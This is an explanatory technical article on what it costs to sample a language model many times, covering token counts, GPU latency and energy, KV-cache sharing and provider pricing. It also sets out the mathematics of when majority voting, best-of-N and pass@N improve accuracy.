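# The cost of sampling a language model many times: tokens, latency and energy

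## What repeated sampling is and where its cost arises

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question several times and combining the answers into one. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually give a somewhat different answer each time. Some of those answers may be right and others wrong, so a vote among eight or thirty-two of them is often more accurate than a single answer. Each complete answer is called a sample (some papers say candidate, path or rollout), and N is the number of samples per question.

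Drawing N samples from a language model produces about N times as much text as drawing one. But the waiting time and electricity use can be far from N times as great, because of how the chips that run these models generate text.

### Why the same question gives different answers

Language models work with tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each drawn token changes the probabilities of all later ones, so two runs that first differ at the fifth token may have little in common by the five-hundredth.

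The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Repeated sampling needs a temperature above 0, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. Some commercial models don't let the caller choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out of their requests, and AWS's *Anthropic — Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only value that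 the earlier model accepts.

Repeating a request at temperature 0 can produce different answers, though in theory they should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting the large numbers first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server splits its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling together, which depends on other customers' use. When two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny discrepancy can change which one is chosen. In the company's own test, which tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) summarises, 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different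 answers, which first diverged at about the 103rd token.

### What to do with N answers

The simplest procedure is self-consistency. The software draws N samples, extracts the final answer from each (a number, say, or the letter of a multiple-choice option), discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. If aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, it returns the a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. This is called a majority vote, though Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, point out that on their hardest problems the winner often has only a plurality. Three votes out of eight are enough if no other answer gets more than two. To break ties, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, keep whichever tied answer appeared first, so drawing two samples always returns the same answer as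 drawing only the first.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It used prompts that led a model to write out its reasoning, and replaced the single greedy answer with a vote over 40 samples per question, drawn at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7. In one example, the model had to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy answer was 40 miles, while two of the sampled answers reached the correct 25 by different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The paper lists the extra computation as a limitation and suggests starting with 5 or 10 samples, since accuracy levels off.

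Voting needs answers that software can compare. Samples of an essay or a computer program don't match word for word, so the usual alternative is best-of-N, in which a scorer grades each sample and the one with the highest grade becomes the answer. The scorer may be a second model trained for grading or a measure of the first model's own confidence. A third procedure gives all the samples to a model that writes a new final answer, which can combine steps and corrections from different samples.

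These procedures differ in how much computation and delay they add. Counting votes takes almost no processor time, so with self-consistency nearly all the computation and delay come from generating the samples. A grading model has to read the question and an answer once for each of the N samples. A model that writes the final answer has to read the question plus all N samples, so eight answers of 1,000 tokens make a prompt of more than 8,000 tokens. It also can't start until the slowest sample is complete.

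### One request on a GPU

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units and their own fast memory. That memory holds the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Meta's LLaMA 2-13B has 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer. It also stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every prompt token in every layer, in what is called the KV cache. In the decode stage, the model processes only the newest token, using the cached keys and values of the earlier tokens. It adds the newest token's keys and values to the cache and produces the probabilities for the next token. The model repeats this step until it generates an end marker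 or reaches a length limit. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 passes through the model, one after another.

Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text at every step. The work of comparing tokens with one another would then grow with the cube of the text's length instead of the square, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

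Prefill takes far less time per token than generation. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Prefill of a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds a token. Generating an answer took about 45 milliseconds a token, some 150 times as long. *SARATHI* (2023) reports a gap of up to 200 times for a smaller model on another GPU.

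### Arithmetic and memory

To process a token, the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from its memory and multiply with them. During prefill, it fetches each block of parameters once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens. The multiplying takes longer than the fetching, so prefill is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. During decode, the GPU fetches the same parameters for only one token. The multiplying finishes almost at once and the arithmetic units sit idle until the next block arrives, so decode is memory-bound. In one large part of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B, Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured about 95 operations per byte fetched during prefill and about 8 during decode.

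The idle arithmetic units are what makes repeated sampling cheaper than it looks. Once the parameters have arrived, the GPU can use them for a second sequence, or a fiftieth, with hardly any extra fetching. What does grow is the KV cache, because every sequence has its own. How To Scale Your Model turns this into a lower bound on the duration of one decode step:

step time ≥ (batch size × KV cache per sequence + size of the parameters) / memory bandwidth

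Batch size here means the number of sequences that the chip advances together. The textbook calculates the minimum time per step for a model the size of LLaMA 2-13B on eight of Google's TPU chips, and the same reasoning applies to GPUs. In a version with a compact cache of 1.34 gigabytes per sequence, one sequence needs at least 4.2 milliseconds per step and eight sequences need at least 5.6, so the chips generate eight times as much text in a third more time. With the model's original cache, which is five times larger, the minimum rises from 5.0 milliseconds for one sequence to 12.1 for eight, about 2.4 times as long. Since the cache grows with every token, long answers gain less from batching than short ones do.

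Batching saves time only up to a certain batch size. Beyond it, arithmetic takes longer than fetching data from memory, and each further sequence adds its full share of time. The textbook puts this point at 240 sequences for the TPU in its example, and *SARATHI* found that decode became compute-intensive only at a batch of 256. Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic, but *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised chips, models both stages and finds that prefill moves towards the memory limit when prompts are very short, around 64 tokens, or very long.

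Memory usually runs out well before such a ceiling is reached. *PipeMax* (2026) estimates that 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each on Qwen3-32B need about 133 gigabytes of KV cache, or 0.26 gigabytes per sequence. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up about 65 of them. That leaves room for fewer than sixty such sequences, or about seven if each is 8,192 tokens long.

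### Continuous batching

Early serving software ran requests in batches and waited for every request in a batch to finish. If one of eight answers is 2,000 tokens long and the other seven are 200, the GPU spends 1,800 steps generating a single sequence while seven places in the batch are empty. Samples for a single question can differ that much in length. In 115,200 samples from six reasoning models, Park and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 5,575 tokens and incorrect ones 16,128.

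Continuous batching removes most of the waste. After every step, the scheduler replaces finished sequences with waiting requests. The serving system Orca introduced the technique, and according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), all modern serving systems have adopted it. As *CoRun* (2026) describes, the number of requests in the batch and their lengths can change from one step to the next, and many systems run parts of a new request's prefill between the decode steps of the others.

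When a user draws N samples from a shared server, the samples may run together, at different times, or in a batch full of other people's requests. Their cost to the operator depends on the server's occupancy, the number of sequences it is processing. Seven additional samples on a nearly empty GPU mostly use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, but on a full GPU they take places that other requests are waiting for.

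### Units, symbols and the rule of N times

P is the length of the prompt and L is the average length of an answer, both in tokens. L includes reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards its answer, because the GPU has to compute them whether or not the user sees them. N samples therefore require N × L generated tokens and between P and N × P prompt tokens, since a server can process a shared prompt once for all samples.

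Tokens measure the amount of text, seconds measure the wait, and joules measure the energy. A chip that draws 300 watts for ten seconds uses 3,000 joules. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, which is 3,600 joules. Paid interfaces charge users in dollars, by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a 500-token question with a 2,000-token answer costs 8.4 cents. Eight separate requests of that size cost 67 cents, regardless of how efficiently the provider runs them on its hardware.

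Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured latency and energy for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, running GSM8K questions on an A100. Going from one sample to eight in a single batch multiplied the generated tokens by about eight. The average wait rose by a factor of 1.5, from 5.26 to 7.64 seconds, and the energy per question by a factor of 1.6, from 596 to 975 joules (0.17 to 0.27 watt-hours). Generating the eight samples one after another used nearly five times as much energy as the single batch, or roughly eight times the energy of one answer. They also reviewed six well-known earlier studies of repeated sampling. All six stated N, but none reported energy or how the samples were grouped into calls.

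The energy used by repeated sampling also depends on the kind of question. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, tested models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that drawing five samples per question used 2.0 times as much energy as drawing one on coding tasks, 2.6 times as much on mathematics and 4.7 times as much on common-sense questions. The common-sense answers were one token long, the label of a multiple-choice option, so almost all the work was prefill. The experiment deliberately repeated prefill for every sample, and prefill leaves little arithmetic capacity idle for a larger batch to use.

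## What extra samples buy in accuracy

Extra samples are worth the tokens, time and energy only if they help the model answer more questions correctly. Whether they do depends mostly on how often the right answer appears among the samples and which wrong answers it competes with.

### A vote between two answers

The simplest case is a question with only two possible answers, such as yes or no. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among five samples is right when three, four or all five of them are right, and the chance of that is

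10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

If each of five independent samples is right with probability p, a majority vote is right with probability 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵. The 10 and the 5 count the sets of three or four samples that could be the right ones. At p = 0.6 the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 68.3% with five votes. At p = 0.9 it reaches 99.1%. At p = 0.4 voting lowers accuracy to 31.7%, because the wrong answer then has a 60% chance on each sample and wins the vote more often.

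| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 9 | Vote of 21 | At least one right among 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 82.6% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 17.4% | 92.2% |

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding two votes to an odd number, 2n + 1:

change in accuracy = C(2n+1, n+1) × [p(1−p)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2p−1)

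Here C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. Two new votes can change the outcome only if the earlier vote was decided by a margin of one, so the formula counts only those cases. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Each further pair of votes changes accuracy less than the pair before. At p = 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 4.8 percentage points, going from three to five adds 3.5, and going from 19 to 21 adds 1.2.

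When samples vote between two answers and a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer. The sixth sample therefore takes as much compute as the fifth but does not improve accuracy.

A benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty, so taking more votes can raise its average accuracy, lower it, or do one and then the other. In one of Liu's examples, a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on three-fifths of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 60% with one sample, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five. After that, the losses on the harder questions outweigh the gains on the easier ones, and accuracy returns to 60% with unlimited samples. Liu also plots five populations of questions that all start at 75%. More votes leave one unchanged and lower another, while a third dips and later rises above its starting point.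 Single-sample accuracy alone therefore can't predict how voting will change a model's accuracy.

### Voting returns the most frequent answer

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs only a plurality of the votes to win. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives the example of a right answer with a 35% chance per sample, which will probably win if the most likely wrong answer has a 10% chance.

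*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof of where the vote ends up. Let γ be the gap between the probabilities of the model's most frequent answer and its second most frequent, and let A be the number of possible answers. The vote then returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

1 − (A−1) × e^(−Nγ²/2)

As N grows, this probability approaches 1, whichever answer is correct. More samples therefore make the output more predictable, but they make it more accurate only on questions where the model's most likely answer is right. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own method, which finds the most frequent answer with fewer samples.

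Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that, as the number of samples grows, vote accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most frequent one. Single-sample accuracy is the average over the same questions of p, the probability that one sample is correct. Subtracting it from the first number gives the accuracy that unlimited votes would add or take away.

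*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. It drew 64 samples per question from two small models that don't use long reasoning. The vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 49.5 to 63.6%) and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

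Both findings can hold because gains and losses differ in size. If the right answer has a 30% chance and a wrong one has 40%, unlimited voting lowers accuracy on that question by 30 points. If the right answer is the most likely one, at 40%, voting raises accuracy by 60 points. Qwen's worst question lost 47 points and its best gained 66. Voting is still the better choice here for average accuracy, although 64 times the generated text is a lot for a gain of two to four points. Random guessing would score 25%, so both models were near the limit of their knowledge.

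### What correlated errors change

The formulas so far assume independent samples. Samples drawn separately for the same question are independent, since each is a random draw from the same probabilities. When many questions are pooled, though, samples for the same question are correlated. If one is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next is more likely to be wrong too.

Fortuna and Bertalanič express this as a number, ρ, equal to the variance of p across questions divided by p̄(1−p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Then ρ is 1, and a vote of a thousand is no better than one sample. If p is 0.6 on every question, ρ is 0 and a large enough vote gets nearly everything right. In between, for questions with two possible answers, voting can change accuracy by at most

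2p̄(1−p̄)(1−ρ)

At an average accuracy of 60% and ρ = 0.9, that comes to 4.8 points, however many samples the user pays for.

The same authors tested 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters with up to 30 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five samples 34.1%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 31.3%. A calculation that treated samples on the same question as independent predicted the vote accuracy to within 0.5 points on average, so differences in question difficulty explain almost entirely why voting helped so little. However, the prompts told the models to answer first and explain afterwards, and only two of the 13 reasoned before answering. Models that work through a problem first may gain more from voting.

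Voting also works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with a modest share of the votes. If many samples give the same wrong answer, it can outvote the right one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The main test drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model's parameters. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

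Across eight model set-ups on MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that didn't. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points of accuracy, against 3.5 for the others, because they had fewer errors to correct. Although reasoning made wrong answers harder to outvote, it also made them less common. In the two Qwen models, it reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

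### At least one right answer

Vote accuracy is often confused with the chance that at least one of the N samples is right, which researchers call pass@N. For independent samples it is

1 − (1−p)ᴺ

At p = 0.4 and N = 5, pass@N, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is 92.2%, while a majority vote is right 31.7% of the time. Pass@N rises with every sample on any question the model has some chance of answering correctly, so it always looks better than a vote. It is the accuracy best-of-N would reach with a perfect scorer. For computer programs, a thorough set of tests comes close to being one. For most other questions, a person or another system still has to pick out the right answer.

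Ousherovitch and Tewari's results show that the chance of at least one right answer can differ widely from the accuracy of a majority vote. They trained versions of the small model Mistral-7B on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. In a version trained to give answers only, the chance of at least one right answer rose from 15.8% with one sample to 59.8% with 64. In a version trained on worked solutions, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 21.9% to 23.9% over the same range. The difference in training changed single-sample accuracy by only about six points, so it can't explain why one measure rose by 44 points and the other by two.

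Pass@N also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a four-option question, 30 random guesses include the right letter more than 99.9% of the time. Pass@N is more informative for open-ended answers, which are harder to guess. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, pass@30 on GSM8K was 54.4%, about 20 points above the accuracy of a single sample. A better way of choosing among the 30 samples could improve on single-sample accuracy by at most that amount.

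### How the error falls across a dataset

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explain how quickly a vote approaches its limit. They call a question aligned if the model's most frequent answer is correct and misaligned if it isn't. On an aligned question, let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The chance that a vote of N samples picks something else is then at most about

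e^(−mN), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

The quantity m is called the margin. The full bound includes a small correction that shrinks as N grows. The same formula describes how fast the vote settles on the wrong answer when a question is misaligned.

The number of samples a question needs depends heavily on the margin. When the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, m is 0.4, and 12 samples bring the formula's value under 1%. At 0.6 and 0.4, m is about 0.02 and the number rises to 228. At 0.51 and 0.49, it is about 23,000. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the number needed still differs greatly between questions.

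On a single question, the error shrinks exponentially as samples are added. Across a dataset it shrinks much more slowly, because some questions have margins close to zero. With N samples, the vote has mostly settled questions with margins well above 1/N, while those with margins well below 1/N are still close to a toss-up. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to the share of questions with margins under 1/N.

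That share falls slowly because the margin is the square of √p₁ − √p₂, so a margin below 1/N means a difference below 1/√N. If small differences of every size are about equally common, the share of questions still unsettled falls in proportion to 1/√N. The paper proves this for several families of artificial datasets, including one in which every possible pair of p₁ and p₂ is equally likely. A relationship in which the error is proportional to a fixed power of N is called a power law.

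If the gap between the vote's accuracy and its limit shrinks as the −1/2 power of the number of samples, halving the gap takes four times as many samples and four times as much generated text. For example, if ten samples leave the vote 4 points short of its limit, 40 leave it 2 points short and 160 leave it 1 point short.

To test the theory, the paper draws 100 samples per question from three open models, uses them to estimate each margin, and simulates votes by redrawing from the stored answers. The margins closely matched the measured speed at which the error fell on individual questions, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00 in the four plotted combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama-3.2-3B on the open-ended questions of GSM8K, the error over the whole dataset followed a power law. With Qwen2.5-32B on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, it often fell and then rose, or the reverse.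 The paper's tentative explanation is that having only four options makes wrong answers coincide more often, which creates more misaligned questions. Because easy questions need so few samples, the paper also proposes dividing the sampling budget unequally among questions, which is the idea behind stopping rules based on agreement among votes.

### Strong models on easy benchmarks

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that as models have improved, repeated sampling has become wasteful and may even lower accuracy. Loo tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answered questions with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 samples, and Flash-Lite also with 20. Another model read all the samples and chose the most consistent answer, and a model also graded that answer against a reference. The questions came from MATH-500 and HotpotQA, which requires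 combining facts from several documents.

Going from one sample to 20 raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 points and used about 20 times the tokens. On MATH-500, Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times the tokens of a single sample. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15.

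The argument that extra samples are wasteful is sound for these benchmarks, because a model that is already right 98% of the time can gain at most two points. Extra samples did eliminate four-fifths of Pro's remaining errors, and the first two accounted for three-quarters of that improvement. By contrast, PaLM-540B had more room to improve on GSM8K in 2022 and gained 18 points.

The evidence that extra samples harm accuracy is much weaker. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so the 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA is a single question, and the slight decline on MATH-500 could also be very few questions. Loo gives no confidence intervals, but for a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the 95% confidence interval on 250 questions is about ±2.7 points. Using the same questions for every N makes comparisons less noisy, but hardly enough to make a slight decline convincing.

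The decline may also come from the model that chose the answers. Loo attributes it to extra samples adding an occasional wrong path that the chooser can't always filter out. When votes are counted instead, more samples bring accuracy closer to 100% on questions a model usually gets right, such as those with p = 0.9. Althoubi found that on questions the model mostly got right, voting over eight samples produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. Unlike a vote count, a model that reads 15 solutions can be swayed by a persuasive minority. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model mostly gets wrong, as in Bahuguna's experiment, but a model with 98% accuracy has few of those. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be too easy to show where repeated sampling still helps.

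### Hard problems and long tasks

Extra samples improve accuracy more when a model's single-sample accuracy is lower. Park and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem from their six reasoning models, which range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, a single sample was right 60.7% of the time, a vote of 32 was right 75.0% of the time, and at least one sample was right 83.1% of the time. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC problems, the figures were 93.8%, 96.5% and 99.1%. Voting added 14.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.7 on the easier problems.

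The 8.1-point gap between the vote and pass@32 comes from problems where at least one sample was correct but the vote chose a wrong answer. Guessing explains little of this gap, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In one AMC problem, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 2 most often, while the correct answer, 9, got fewer votes.

Whether a problem is hard depends on the model. Among the same six, the vote's accuracy on the 2025 AIME ranged from 33.3% for the smallest model to 86.7% for two of the stronger ones. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with human experts grading the full solutions. Generating more solutions in parallel raised accuracy there too, but only up to a limit. With three problems and five trials, the test can show that there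 is a limit but gives little indication of where it is.

Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, can vote at each step. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents that used the open model gpt-oss-120b. At every step the model proposed N possible next actions, such as clicking a button. Another model grouped equivalent proposals, and the agent carried out the action proposed most often. N is the number of samples per step, not per task.

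| Samples per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Success on Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, most of the gain came with the first five samples. Going from ten samples to 20 doubled the tokens without improving success, which fell by 0.2 points, the equivalent of one task in one of three runs. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, success fell at every increase in N. These results come from a single run judged by a model, but the total fall of 7.5 points is more than twice the sampling error expected from 300 tasks.

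They think the likely cause is vote splitting. If the grouping step fails to match slightly different versions of the same sensible action, their votes are split and a worse action can win. Tasks on Online-Mind2Web are also longer, averaging 17.4 steps against 8 to 12, so there are more chances for a bad choice to ruin the rest. Letting a model choose among the five proposals raised success there from 20.2% to 27.4%, which suggests that good actions were often among the proposals but voting failed to select them.

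### When more samples help

Majority voting helps when the correct answer is the model's most frequent one but individual samples often miss it. It gains almost nothing when nearly every sample is correct, and when a wrong answer is the most frequent, more votes lower accuracy. Voting suits open-ended questions better than multiple choice because wrong answers can be split among more possibilities.

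When a reliable check exists, such as tests for a program, a right answer is useful even if it appears only once in 30 samples. Checking can therefore justify a much larger N than voting, since pass@N keeps rising on questions where voting has converged on a wrong answer.

A small trial can show which case applies before the user commits to a large N. The user draws, say, eight samples for each of a few hundred questions with known answers and counts the correct samples for each question. For questions with two possible answers, Liu shows that these counts are enough to estimate the accuracy of a vote at N = 1, 3, 5 and 7. They don't in general determine the accuracy at larger N, even with an unlimited number of questions, because different mixtures of easy and hard questions can produce the same counts at eight samples but different accuracies at larger N. To estimate the accuracy of a 32-sample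 vote, the user has to draw about 32 samples for at least some of the questions.

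## Counting tokens: generated, processed and billed

For a trial with 32 samples per question, researchers may report the number of tokens that the model generated, that the GPU had to process or that a provider billed, and they often call all three just "tokens". When prompts are long and answers short, these totals can differ by a factor of more than 100 for the same samples.

### Three counts and their formulas

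Generated tokens are the ones the model writes, including reasoning tokens. If sample i is Lᵢ tokens long, N samples contain

generated tokens = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N = ΣL

Processed tokens also include the prompt. If the software treats each sample as a separate request, it runs prefill N times:

processed tokens, prompt repeated = N × P + ΣL

With prefix sharing, it runs prefill once and all N samples continue from the same KV cache:

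processed tokens, prompt shared = P + ΣL

Both formulas are too high by one token per sample, since the model never has to process the last token it draws.

Kashaniyan and Jannesari call N × P and ΣL "logical" tokens. These counts measure the length of the texts, regardless of how the software produced them. When the researchers drew eight samples in one batch, in smaller groups or one by one, the average number of generated tokens varied by at most 1%. Longer answers therefore can't explain why the one-by-one schedule used nearly five times as much energy.

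Billed tokens are the ones on the invoice. OpenAI applies a separate rate to input, cached input and output tokens and adds up the results. For N separate requests without any caching, that gives

bill = input price × N × P + output price × ΣL

The total number of billed tokens is a poor guide to cost, because output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 25,000 tokens can cost from $0.25 to $1.25.

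### Long answers and short ones

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and ten samples of 500 tokens each, the GPU processes 20,000 + 5,000 = 25,000 tokens if the software repeats the prompt for each sample, and 2,000 + 5,000 = 7,000 if the samples share it. A single sample requires 2,500 tokens, so ten samples require 10 times as many without sharing and 2.8 times as many with it. If each answer is only five tokens, such as a category label, the totals are 20,050 without sharing and 2,050 with it, compared with 2,005 for a single sample.

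| Average answer length | One sample | Ten samples, prompt repeated | Ten samples, prompt shared | Shared total relative to one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2,005 | 20,050 | 2,050 | 1.02 times |
| 500 tokens | 2,500 | 25,000 | 7,000 | 2.8 times |
| 5,000 tokens | 7,000 | 70,000 | 52,000 | 7.4 times |
| 20,000 tokens | 22,000 | 220,000 | 202,000 | 9.2 times |

The last column follows from

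(P + N × L) / (P + L) = 1 + (N − 1) × L / (P + L)

The fraction L / (P + L) is the answer's share of the text in a single request. When this share is close to 1, each further sample adds almost as many processed tokens as a whole request, and when it is close to 0, each adds very few by comparison. On average, N samples take N times as many generated tokens as one sample. They also take roughly N times as many processed tokens when answers are much longer than the prompt, but far fewer when the samples share a long prompt and the answers are short.

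Reasoning models write long answers to mathematics problems. Correct answers in Park and colleagues' test averaged 5,575 tokens. If 32 answers of that length share a 200-token problem statement, the model processes about 31 times as many tokens as it would for one answer, so sharing the prompt saves little.

Answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's experiments, answers to the word problems of GSM8K averaged 251 tokens for Phi-3-mini and 270 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but answers on SciQ, a science test with four options per question, averaged only 3.5 and 1.7 tokens. Jin and colleagues tested one-token answers. By the formula for repeated prompts, drawing five samples instead of one should multiply the processed tokens almost exactly fivefold, which is close to the 4.7-fold rise in energy that they measured.

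A reader model that takes in all the samples and writes a final answer adds about P + ΣL tokens of input, plus its own output. In the example with ten 500-token answers, the input is another 7,000 tokens, which doubles the shared-prompt total. If the same model does the reading and its input begins with the same prompt, it can reuse the prompt's KV cache. It can't reuse the caches of all the samples, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, and most samples now follow other samples instead of coming straight after the prompt. If the sampled model hides its reasoning, the reader model receives only the visible answers, which can be far shorter than ΣL.

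### How software stores a shared prompt

Serving programs such as vLLM divide the KV cache into blocks, each holding the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens, and keep a list of each sequence's blocks. When N samples share a prompt, their lists begin with the same blocks, so the GPU stores the prompt's keys and values only once. Each sample receives new blocks as its answer grows. If the prompt ends partway through a block, a sample needs its own copy of that block before adding tokens to it.

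Each sample still needs memory for the tokens it generates. By the earlier estimate for Qwen3-32B, 1,024 tokens of KV cache take up about 0.26 gigabytes. Ten 500-token answers to a 2,000-token prompt then need 1.8 gigabytes if they share the prompt's cache and 6.3 if they don't. With 16,000-token answers, they need 41 and 46 gigabytes, so sharing has little effect on how many samples fit on the GPU.

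Sharing also saves less computation than the formula P + ΣL suggests. It removes the repeated prefill, but at every decode step each sample still has to consult the keys and values of the whole prompt. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, a proposal for a standard unit of AI computation, estimate what remains. If α is the work of prefilling one prompt token and μ the work of reading its keys and values once, a cached token still takes this fraction of the work of a fresh one:

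μL / (α + μL)

For Llama-3.1-8B on a workstation GPU with 420-token answers, the formula gives 0.64, and a measurement on the same kind of GPU gave 0.58. With the same α and μ, the formula gives about 0.02 for a five-token answer and about 0.90 for a 2,000-token answer. Prefix sharing therefore removes almost all the work of a repeated prompt when answers are short, but only a small part of it when they are long.

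### What providers charge

Some interfaces can return several answers to one request. In OpenAI's chat interface, the setting is called n, and OpenAI charges for the tokens generated in all n answers. According to a user in the developer forum thread *In non-stream mode, when choices have multiple returns*, the caller pays for the input only once, which would make the bill input price × P + output price × ΣL. But OpenAI's newer models reject the setting, even with a value of 1, so N samples from them require N separate requests.

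For those requests, prompt caching can stand in for the missing option. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values and charge less for that part. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for text that it stores for at least 30 minutes, and 0.1 times for text that it reads back. N requests with the same prompt then cost

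input charge = input price × P × [1.25 + 0.1 × (N − 1)]

For ten requests, the bracket comes to 2.15 instead of 10. On GPT-6.2 Astra and a few other recent models, reading cached tokens costs 0.05 times the input price, so ten requests cost 1.7 times the price of one uncached prompt.

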